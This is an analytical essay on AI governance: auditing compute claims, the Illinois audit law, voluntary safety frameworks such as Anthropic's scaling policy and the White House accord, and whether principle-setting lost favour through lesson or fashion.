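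An auditor can check a company's claim about how much computing power it used by counting its chips. Suppose a company says that a project took 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations over 90 days, and its data centre has 10,000 chips that can each do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the chips could have done 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Even if they were busy only half the time, they did nearly twice what the company reported, and the auditor can ask what the other operations were for. There may be an innocent explanation, such as serving customers. The method is useful because chips are physical objects, whereas anyone can easily copy code or a trained model.

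The same project can yield different totals, however, because developers mix operations of different precision and laboratories had no common rule for adding them up. An operation on 8-bit numbers, for example, needs less hardware than one on 64-bit numbers. The report therefore recommended a single detailed trial before anyone required such measurements of every developer.

### A shorter list, and an attempt to repair principles

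Twelve of the 59 authors published a summary and update, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, in *Science* in December 2021 (Avin, Belfield et al., 2021). It kept the seven institutional and software methods and left out the three on hardware. There had been progress on some of the seven. The Partnership on AI was compiling a public database of incidents, Twitter had offered bounties for finding bias in the program that cropped its users' pictures, and developers could add free privacy tools to the two most popular systems for building models. But most red teams still worked inside large companies and government laboratories.

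The update is clearer than the report about when an audit is useful. Avin and colleagues wrote that audits build trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has meaningful consequences.

Stix wanted to improve principles rather than move past them. Stix (2021), in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, drew her method from the EU's ethics guidelines, since they had visibly influenced policy. She recommended three steps for people who write principles for governments:

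1. Before drafting, survey the technology, the existing law and what the public understands. A principle that AI should not unduly influence people is too broad to act on. A survey might find that California already requires bots to identify themselves, but that this rule doesn't cover everything an AI system produces, which gives lawmakers a specific gap to fill.
2. Include the people whom the systems are most likely to harm, and ask the public for comments before, during and after the drafting. The EU's group sought comments on its draft. After publication, the Commission tested the group's checklist through 50 day-long interviews with companies, two surveys and an online forum.
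3. Supply tools for carrying out each principle, and explain who should use them. Here Stix cited the report she had co-written, including its proposals for red teams.

The two approaches therefore overlap, and principles that came with audits and tests would satisfy most of what the 2020 report asked for. But Stix's evidence that her steps work is thin, because she drew them from one success. The Commission had appointed the EU's group and was preparing a law on the same subject, so the guidelines might have shaped that law even without public comment. A better test would compare groups that followed the steps with groups that didn't, where no legislature was waiting for the results. Stix offered her steps only as a preliminary framework for one of the problems that principles face, and did not claim that principles are better than other means.

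### What had become law by late 2026

The recommendation on audits has made the most progress. On 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Illinois became the third American state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The three laws share a core template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

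The Act covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its strictest duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. From January 2028 such a company must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also hire an auditor every year to check its compliance. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. The company must let the auditor read the unredacted documents but may require the auditor to do so on company premises. The company then has 30 days to publish the report with appropriate redactions and send a copy to the state.

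Brundage and colleagues had asked only for a task force to study how to conduct audits, because nobody had yet established methods for auditing AI. Illinois went straight to requiring audits, and its Act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without naming any, so the first auditors will have a lot of freedom to decide what an audit involves.

The Act does less for the other recommendations it touches. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But the Act defines an incident much more narrowly than the 2020 report did. For example, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. Incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, and the public will get anonymous, combined figures starting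 in 2029.

A developer also has to count operations to find out whether the Act applies to it. The count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training, which settles one of the questions that made totals hard to compare. But the Act treats all "integer or floating-point operations" alike, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 64-bit one. The Act addresses red teaming only indirectly, by requiring companies to describe how they use third parties to assess risks.

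The section on frameworks requires summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". The wording resembles that of the 2020 report, but legislators may not have taken it from there. The more important provision forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith, so a careless assurance could break the law.

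The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The 2020 report treated fairness and privacy as equal subjects for verification, but the Act doesn't require audits of either, so it doesn't help the borrower whom the bank turned down.

### Who chooses the claims, and what an audit can miss

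A developer that chooses which claims to publish can leave out any that would fail a check. The makers of Harbour 2 could test ten properties, find that the product does well on seven, and publish verifiable claims about only those seven. An auditor would confirm every claim, and readers would not learn about the other three properties. Brundage and colleagues hoped that their methods would help users and lawmakers make more specific demands, but such demands have an effect only if developers have some reason to meet them.

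The report conceded two further limits. People may not check claims even when they can, because many who say they value privacy still choose the more convenient product. And if someone shows that a claim is false, the people it harmed may have too little power to change anything. The report therefore called for regulation requiring developers to provide evidence on important claims.

The Illinois law requires every developer's framework to address the same ten topics, but each developer still sets its own thresholds. Suppose testers ask a model 100 times for help with a biological weapon. One company might promise extra safeguards if the model gives useful help once, and another only if it does so 50 times. Each would pass its audit as long as it kept to its own rule.

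Some descriptions of the law are therefore too generous. Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* suggests that auditors will examine the models, but the Illinois General Assembly required them to audit the company's compliance, which they might do entirely from documents. The law firm Cooley (2026) described a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes operate "as intended". That is closer, though the company itself decides what is intended.

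An audit can also be as empty as a principle if the auditor wants to please the client. Illinois forbids making an auditor's pay depend on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that in financial accounting, concern for reputation helps keep auditors honest. Arthur Andersen lost its business after it approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, but Enron's shareholders had already lost their money.

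Even a weak audit gives outsiders more to check than a principle does. The Illinois report must describe the auditor's methods, the kind of information the auditor reviewed and any material departures from the rules, and the lead auditor must sign it. If a model later causes a disaster, investigators can compare the report with what happened. The law's audit provisions do less to prevent a disaster, because they don't require a company to hold back a model after a bad report.

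## Why principle-setting lost favour: lesson learned or change of fashion

Between the Asilomar conference of 2017 and the Illinois audit law of 2026, people who worried about advanced AI put less effort into lists of principles and more into tests, audits and statutes. They may have learned that principles achieve little. They may also have moved on because the people around them did. If they were only following a fashion, they may well sign the next unenforced promise instead of questioning it, as someone who had learned the lesson would.

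### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

Researchers learned a lesson if arguments or data led them to expect less from principles and they applied that lower estimate to later choices. If their attention moved elsewhere without such reasons, the change was one of fashion.

Two other explanations compete with these. One is that once many lists of principles existed, another added little. The other is that different ways of influencing AI may have become more useful, even if principles worked as well as ever, because models grew stronger, computer chips became a matter of policy and governments took more interest in AI after 2022.

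Suppose a hospital gives fewer doses of a vaccine this year than last. A trial may have found that the vaccine doesn't work (lesson), or the doctors may have lost interest in it (fashion). Most patients may already have had it (exhaustion), or a better vaccine may have arrived (new openings). The number of doses falls in every case, so telling the cases apart requires looking at when it fell, what the doctors say about it, and what they do when offered a similar vaccine.

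| Explanation | When people would turn away | Reasons they would give | Evidence they would cite | What they would do later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson | After the arguments or data appeared | Principles did not change what developers did | Studies or cases in which principles failed | Discount promises that nobody enforces, and ask for enforcement |
| Fashion | When colleagues and funders turned away | Few, or ones borrowed from others | Little, or the same few sources repeated | Welcome similar promises under a new name |
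| Exhaustion | Once the main organisations had a list | The texts exist, so the next job is to apply them | Counts of documents and of the overlap between them | Keep citing and revising the old lists |
| New openings | After a change in models, chips or politics | Something else can now achieve more | Forecasts of AI progress, data on chips, new bills | Follow the openings, even back to principles |

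Later conduct is the hardest test of whether people learned a lesson, because anyone can give reasons for a change of mind, but acting on it usually requires giving something up. Several of the explanations can be true at once, or true of different people. Most of the AI safety community had never relied much on principles, so many of its members had no earlier support to withdraw.

### The order of events

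In the largest collection of principle documents, the number published each year peaked in 2018. The most cited critiques came out in 2019. Whittlestone and her colleagues at Cambridge published theirs in January, Mittelstadt followed in June, and so did Jobin and her colleagues. If companies and governments were already writing fewer lists by early 2019, these papers came too late to be the cause.

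We can infer little about the researchers from this lag. Mittelstadt began his paper by noting that at least 84 initiatives had published principles, and he couldn't have criticised them before most of them existed. The critics were also mostly different people from those who had published the lists.

The main objection was available from the start, which is a bigger problem for the explanation that researchers learned a lesson. When the Asilomar list appeared in 2017, Gizmodo pointed out that nobody could enforce it. Researchers who changed their minds two years later must have been responding to something besides that argument, such as seeing dozens of companies publish similar lists.

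The number of new documents can fall because many of the organisations that want a list of principles have already published one. Suppose 200 organisations each want to publish one list, and every year half of those without a list publish theirs. They will publish 100 documents in the first year, 50 in the second and 25 in the third. This would look like a collapse in enthusiasm, even though every organisation still valued principles as much as before.

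The San Francisco workshop that led to the 2020 report on verifiable claims is better evidence that researchers had learned a lesson. It took place in April 2019, a month before 42 governments adopted the OECD principles, so some researchers were already discussing how developers could earn trust when principle-setting was close to its greatest success. People who merely follow attention would have had little reason to move on then. The subject was not exhausted either, since the most important text had yet to appear.

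But the workshop was broadly about trust in AI development, and the organisers narrowed the subject afterwards. The published criticism of principles came in April 2020, after the OECD and G20 texts were complete. The view behind it may have formed in either year, so the timing is only moderate evidence for a lesson learned over a change of fashion.

The surge of government interest in AI after 2022 can't explain a turn away from principle-setting that began in 2019, but governments had started to pay attention before 2022. The AI Index found more than three times as many mentions of AI in the US congressional record for the 2019–2020 Congress as for the previous one. It also found that by December 2020 more than 30 countries and regions had followed Canada's 2017 example and published a national AI strategy. Researchers who wanted to influence policy therefore already had more opportunities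 to do so in 2019 than in 2017.

Evidence in the same report makes a simple loss of interest in AI ethics unlikely. The number of AI conference papers with ethics-related words in their titles had grown since 2015. Three of the five ethical AI news topics that drew the most attention in 2020 were the European Commission's White Paper, Google's dismissal of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and IBM's exit from face recognition. The other two, a new United Nations committee on AI ethics and an ethics plan from the Vatican, were closer to principle-setting. If there was a change of fashion, it was in which AI ethics topics drew attention.

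### What people gave as their reasons

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) criticised principles mainly because they bound nobody and outsiders couldn't check compliance. These were good arguments, and the kind one would expect if the field had learned a lesson, but little data supported them. The best-known experiment, on the ACM's code of ethics, covered only hypothetical situations.

Later writers sometimes overstated the strength of that experiment. *Ethics of AI* (2021), a systematic review of research on AI principles, reported that the code had "no impact" on ethical decisions, which the experiment was too small to establish. When people repeat a finding without its caveats, readers can come to believe it because they see it so often, and a fashion spreads this way even when it began with a real study.

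Better data would have compared developers' conduct before and after they adopted principles. The AI Index found that in 2021 the field still lacked benchmarks for measuring how public discussion of ethics related to the development of the technology. It cited a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which the share of companies taking steps to reduce privacy risks was the same in 2020 as in 2019. That comparison covers only one year and one kind of risk, and it doesn't separate companies that had principles from companies that didn't.

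In a note to *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser, the grant-maker who reported little consensus about which goals to pursue, listed the research since 2015 that had taught him the most about AI governance. He named work by OpenAI and Open Philanthropy on how soon powerful AI might arrive, studies of the computer chip supply chain, and Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, a book about a future economy of emulated human minds. Nothing on the list concerns ethical principles or why they fail. If disappointment with principles had changed his views, he would probably have mentioned a study of them. The list is what one would expect if new opportunities had drawn his attention instead.

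*Advanced AI Governance*, a long literature review, gives a similar impression. It attributes the field's growth to the improving capabilities of AI systems, which made the stakes clearer. Its summary of policy proposals covers pauses in AI development, licences, safety practices inside laboratories, control of inputs such as chips, and new national and international institutions. The summary doesn't include another list of principles or mention disappointment with the existing ones.

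Allan Dafoe, whose 2017 talk had included principles among many suggestions, told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that technology merely opens a door, and that military and economic competition forces people through it. He formed this view well before any of these documents appeared, having studied the question as an undergraduate and again in his doctoral work in the early 2010s. He concluded that in some situations the system pushes back against reformers as hard as they push, so they should put their effort where it will have a lasting effect.

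On that view, a company that restrains itself on principle will come under pressure from competitors that don't, so its restraint may not last. A person who already believed this in 2012 didn't need to learn it from the failure of principles in 2019. Dafoe's case therefore supports neither the lesson explanation nor the fashion explanation, because his reasons were older than the supposed change.

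### The Future of Life Institute after Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute is the best organisation to follow, because it had put the most into principles and its later demands can be dated. If it had learned a lesson, one would expect it to have stopped relying on voluntary action at some point and to have given the failure of earlier voluntary efforts as the reason.

The institute's most famous demand after the critiques of 2019, its open letter of March 2023 calling for a pause, still relied on voluntary action. It was much more specific than anything in the Asilomar list, since everyone could tell which companies had stopped. But the institute was again collecting signatures, and signing required little. The laboratories kept training their models, and according to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), one signatory, Elon Musk, went on to found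 an AI laboratory of his own.

The letter came four years after the leading critiques but only months after ChatGPT, so new opportunities to campaign explain its timing better than a lesson about principles does. If its main aim was to get people talking about the danger, it may also have succeeded. A campaigner who no longer expected companies to obey such a letter could still have thought it worth publishing.

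By 2026 the institute was calling for legislation. In February the US Department of Defense was in a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let its products be used for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Angelo (2026), in *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to 'woke AI' startup Anthropic*, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given the company until that Friday to cooperate or lose $200 million. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits on 27 February, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

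Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, responded the same day in the institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026). He praised Anthropic and OpenAI for upholding these red lines and urged other companies to do the same. He also wrote that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy", and asked lawmakers to write the red lines into law.

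His reason sounds like a lesson about voluntary promises, though it was prompted by a promise that Anthropic kept despite government pressure to abandon it and the risk of losing a large contract. A law binding companies would not have settled this dispute unless it also bound the Pentagon. Tegmark argued that a good policy is fragile if it depends on one company's firmness, and he could have said the same in 2017 about any of the Asilomar principles.

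The Future of Life Institute applied the same standard to the White House in June. President Trump had signed an order that let the government examine the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before their release, if their developers agreed (Fortune, 2026). In *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who had helped draft the Asilomar principles and by then ran the institute, called the order a step in the right direction. He added that voluntary frameworks were not enough and asked for a mandatory review that would let the government block a release.

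"'Just trust the companies' has never been a viable policy," Aguirre wrote. If he were reporting a lesson, he would more naturally have said that the institute used to trust companies and had stopped. He may have meant only that trust alone had never been enough, which is consistent with what the institute did in 2017. Either way, he didn't present the demand for law as a result of what had happened to the Asilomar principles.

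In any case, the institute had not given up on principles. Five days after Tegmark's statement, a coalition that he had helped to coordinate published a declaration of 34 principles on AI, which the institute had also helped to organise. The list is half as long again as Asilomar's and covers five themes: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power, protecting human experience, human agency and liberty, and corporate accountability.

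The new list differs from Asilomar's in ways that matter, however:

- **Signatories.** The Asilomar organisers wanted the support of people who built AI. The 2026 coalition included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, faith organisations, the conservative Steve Bannon and the former presidential candidate Ralph Nader, as well as researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.
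- **Demands.** AFP reported that the measures included mandatory labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI systems, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. Only lawmakers can do most of this.
- **Pressure.** The institute was also spending $8 million on advertisements aimed at voters in five states.

The declaration served mainly to legitimise a set of demands and lay the groundwork for law, while the Asilomar list had also aimed to guide researchers. A teachers' union can help with the push for law by asking its members to call their senators, even though it can't build safer AI itself. This change could reflect a limited lesson, that principles need someone with power behind them. It could equally reflect new political opportunities, because AI worried far more voters by 2026 than in 2017, when such a coalition would have been much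 harder to form.

The Future of Life Institute has changed its methods more than its aims. The Asilomar principles included calls to avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons and to strictly control AI that improves itself. In September 2026 the institute cosponsored a forum in New York at which ministers called on states to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and it urged the public to press AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. Its account of the Asilomar conference still describes the principles as a guide to its work. So the institute didn't repudiate the principles, but looked for stronger ways to pursue them when these became available.

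### Did the lesson carry over to later promises?

Anyone who had concluded from 2016–2019 that unenforced promises achieve little should have been wary of the best-known successors to principles, the safety frameworks that AI companies began to publish in 2023. Anthropic issued the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

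The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, such as being able to give useful help to someone building a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment. This was far more specific than a promise to make AI "safe", so Anthropic had evidently taken the complaint about vagueness seriously.

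They had done much less about enforcement. Anthropic tested its own models, decided whether they had passed a threshold, and could rewrite the policy. The policy also had an escape clause, which in 2023 let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened the clause to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures.

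On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version, which no longer implies that the company will pause. Holden Karnofsky, who had attended the Asilomar conference as head of Open Philanthropy, led the rewriting. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) published its own assessment of what the earlier policy had achieved:

- It had pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and to activate a stricter level of safeguards in May 2025.
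- OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had begun to require developers to publish such documents.
- The thresholds had not produced the agreement about risk that Anthropic hoped for, because it often couldn't tell whether a model had passed one.
- Governments had acted slowly, and a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models.

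Even an honest company may not know whether any promise with a technical trigger has come into force. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests are too weak to establish that the risk is high. Longer laboratory trials would give better evidence, but more powerful models are available by the time researchers finish one.

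Anthropic's argument for dropping the pause resembles the dilemma of the five banks. A developer that stops alone takes all the losses, while its competitors carry on and the danger remains. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit it had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They thought it better to be honest about this than to keep a promise the company would not follow. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agreed that it was better to withdraw a commitment openly than to break it silently later, though he concluded that Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments.

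So Anthropic did learn from experience, and said so publicly. But when competition makes a promise too hard to keep, one can conclude either that somebody outside the company must enforce it on everyone or that the company should promise less and disclose more. The new policy mostly follows the second course. Anthropic will publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals and not "hard commitments". It now presents the most demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

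Williams and Freund argued that if competition is the core problem, Anthropic should, by its own logic, be campaigning harder for regulation than it was. They also noted that the company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. By 26 May 2026, according to its website, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

Williams and Freund's own reaction is some evidence that a lesson was learned. They wrote that losing the pause commitment worried them less than others, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely and partly because the escape clause had always made the commitment conditional. Someone who had learned to discount unenforced promises would have treated the pledge the same way. But they mentioned their earlier doubt only after Anthropic had dropped the pledge, when doubting it was easy, and they acknowledged that many people had understood it as binding.

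Within days of publishing the new policy, which gave up one unenforced promise, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand and so kept to another limit that nobody could force it to observe. This may be because it had less to lose by refusing than by pausing. The contract was worth a fixed $200 million, while a pause could have lost Anthropic its place among the leading developers for a period that nobody could predict. Anthropic could also be certain that the Pentagon wanted to keep the option of mass surveillance, but it couldn't be certain that a model had crossed a threshold. So voluntary promises aren't all worthless, but they are weakest where the stakes are highest.

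The White House accord of September 2026 is another test. Executives of six companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed the one-page document, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). They agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) noted that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

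On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* had reported that the White House was weighing whether to make the accord binding, but the December announcement contains only voluntary steps.

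| Promise | When it applies | What outsiders could check | Who outside could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles (2017) | Always, or whenever AI becomes advanced enough | Very little | Nobody |
| Anthropic's first policy (2023) | When Anthropic finds that a model has passed a threshold | Which safeguards Anthropic says it has introduced | Nobody |
| Anthropic's third policy (2026) | On a timetable | Whether the reports appear, and what an outside reviewer says in certain cases | Nobody |
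| White House accord (2026) | By set dates | Whether a company has hired an auditor | Nobody, formally |

Over nine years the promises gained clearer triggers, dates and outside auditors, but enforcement, the last column, hardly changed. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, might be able to treat a broken public promise as deception, and it has opened an investigation into several AI companies. That enforcement would be indirect and would depend on the agency choosing to act. Baker Botts also says the accord doesn't appear to cover the wider AI industry, so competitors outside it could still undercut the signatories.

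This counts against the lesson explanation if researchers and companies could have had enforceable rules in 2023 but preferred voluntary ones. But if no government was ready to legislate, someone who fully understood the weakness of unenforced promises might still have accepted one because it was better than nothing and might later become law. Anthropic says it hoped from the beginning that its policy would inform legislation, and to some extent the policy did.

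The accord is weaker evidence than Anthropic's policy, because the Trump administration wanted self-regulation regardless of what safety researchers thought. Still, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who both attended the Asilomar conference, run companies that signed the accord.

### A rough estimate of lesson against fashion

Bayes' rule combines such pieces of evidence by multiplying the odds one would give before seeing them by a likelihood ratio for each piece. Here, the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if principle-setting lost favour because of a lesson learned, divided by its probability if the cause was a change of fashion. A ratio above 1 favours the lesson explanation, and a ratio below 1 favours fashion.

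All the numbers below are invented. They only illustrate how much each piece of evidence would matter to someone who judged it this way.

- **Starting odds: 1.** Lesson and fashion begin equally likely.
- **Timing: 2.** Researchers discussing other approaches while the OECD principles were still on their way is twice as likely if they had learned something.
- **Reasons given: 1.5.** They published sensible arguments, but people who follow a fashion usually have arguments too.
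- **Later unenforced promises: 3/7.** Perhaps there was a 30% chance of seeing such promises if people had learned the lesson, and a 70% chance if they hadn't.

The odds of lesson against fashion are then:

1 × 2 × 1.5 × 3/7 = 9/7

Odds of 9 to 7 give the lesson-learned explanation a probability of 9/(9 + 7), or about 56%. That is only slightly above even, although two of the three pieces of evidence favour this explanation.

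| Assumption that changes | Odds of lesson against fashion | Probability of lesson |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 to 7 | 56% |
| Later promises are equally likely either way (ratio 1) | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| The reasons add nothing to the timing (ratio 1) | 6 to 7 | 46% |
| Fashion starts out three times as likely as lesson | 3 to 7 | 30% |

Of the three pieces of evidence, the later promises make the largest difference. Someone who thinks voluntary commitments were the best anyone could get in 2023 should use a ratio close to 1, which gives about 75%, while someone who thinks companies chose them to avoid regulation might use a ratio below 3/7.

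Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once one knows which explanation is true, and they probably aren't. Researchers at Cambridge published one of the main critiques in 2019 and also helped to lead the 2020 report, so the timing and the reasons partly reflect the same people. If one already knows that this group was looking for alternatives early, its published arguments for doing so add less evidence. The third row of the table shows the extreme case, in which the arguments add nothing and "lesson learned" becomes slightly less likely than "change of fashion".

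The calculation leaves out exhaustion and new openings, although both fit the dates well and new openings fit Muehlhauser's reasons better than either lesson or fashion. If those two explanations together were as likely as lesson and fashion combined, the probability of lesson would fall from 56% to 28%. This assumes that only one of the four explanations can be true, but a researcher could have lost some faith in principles in 2019 and also found something better to do.
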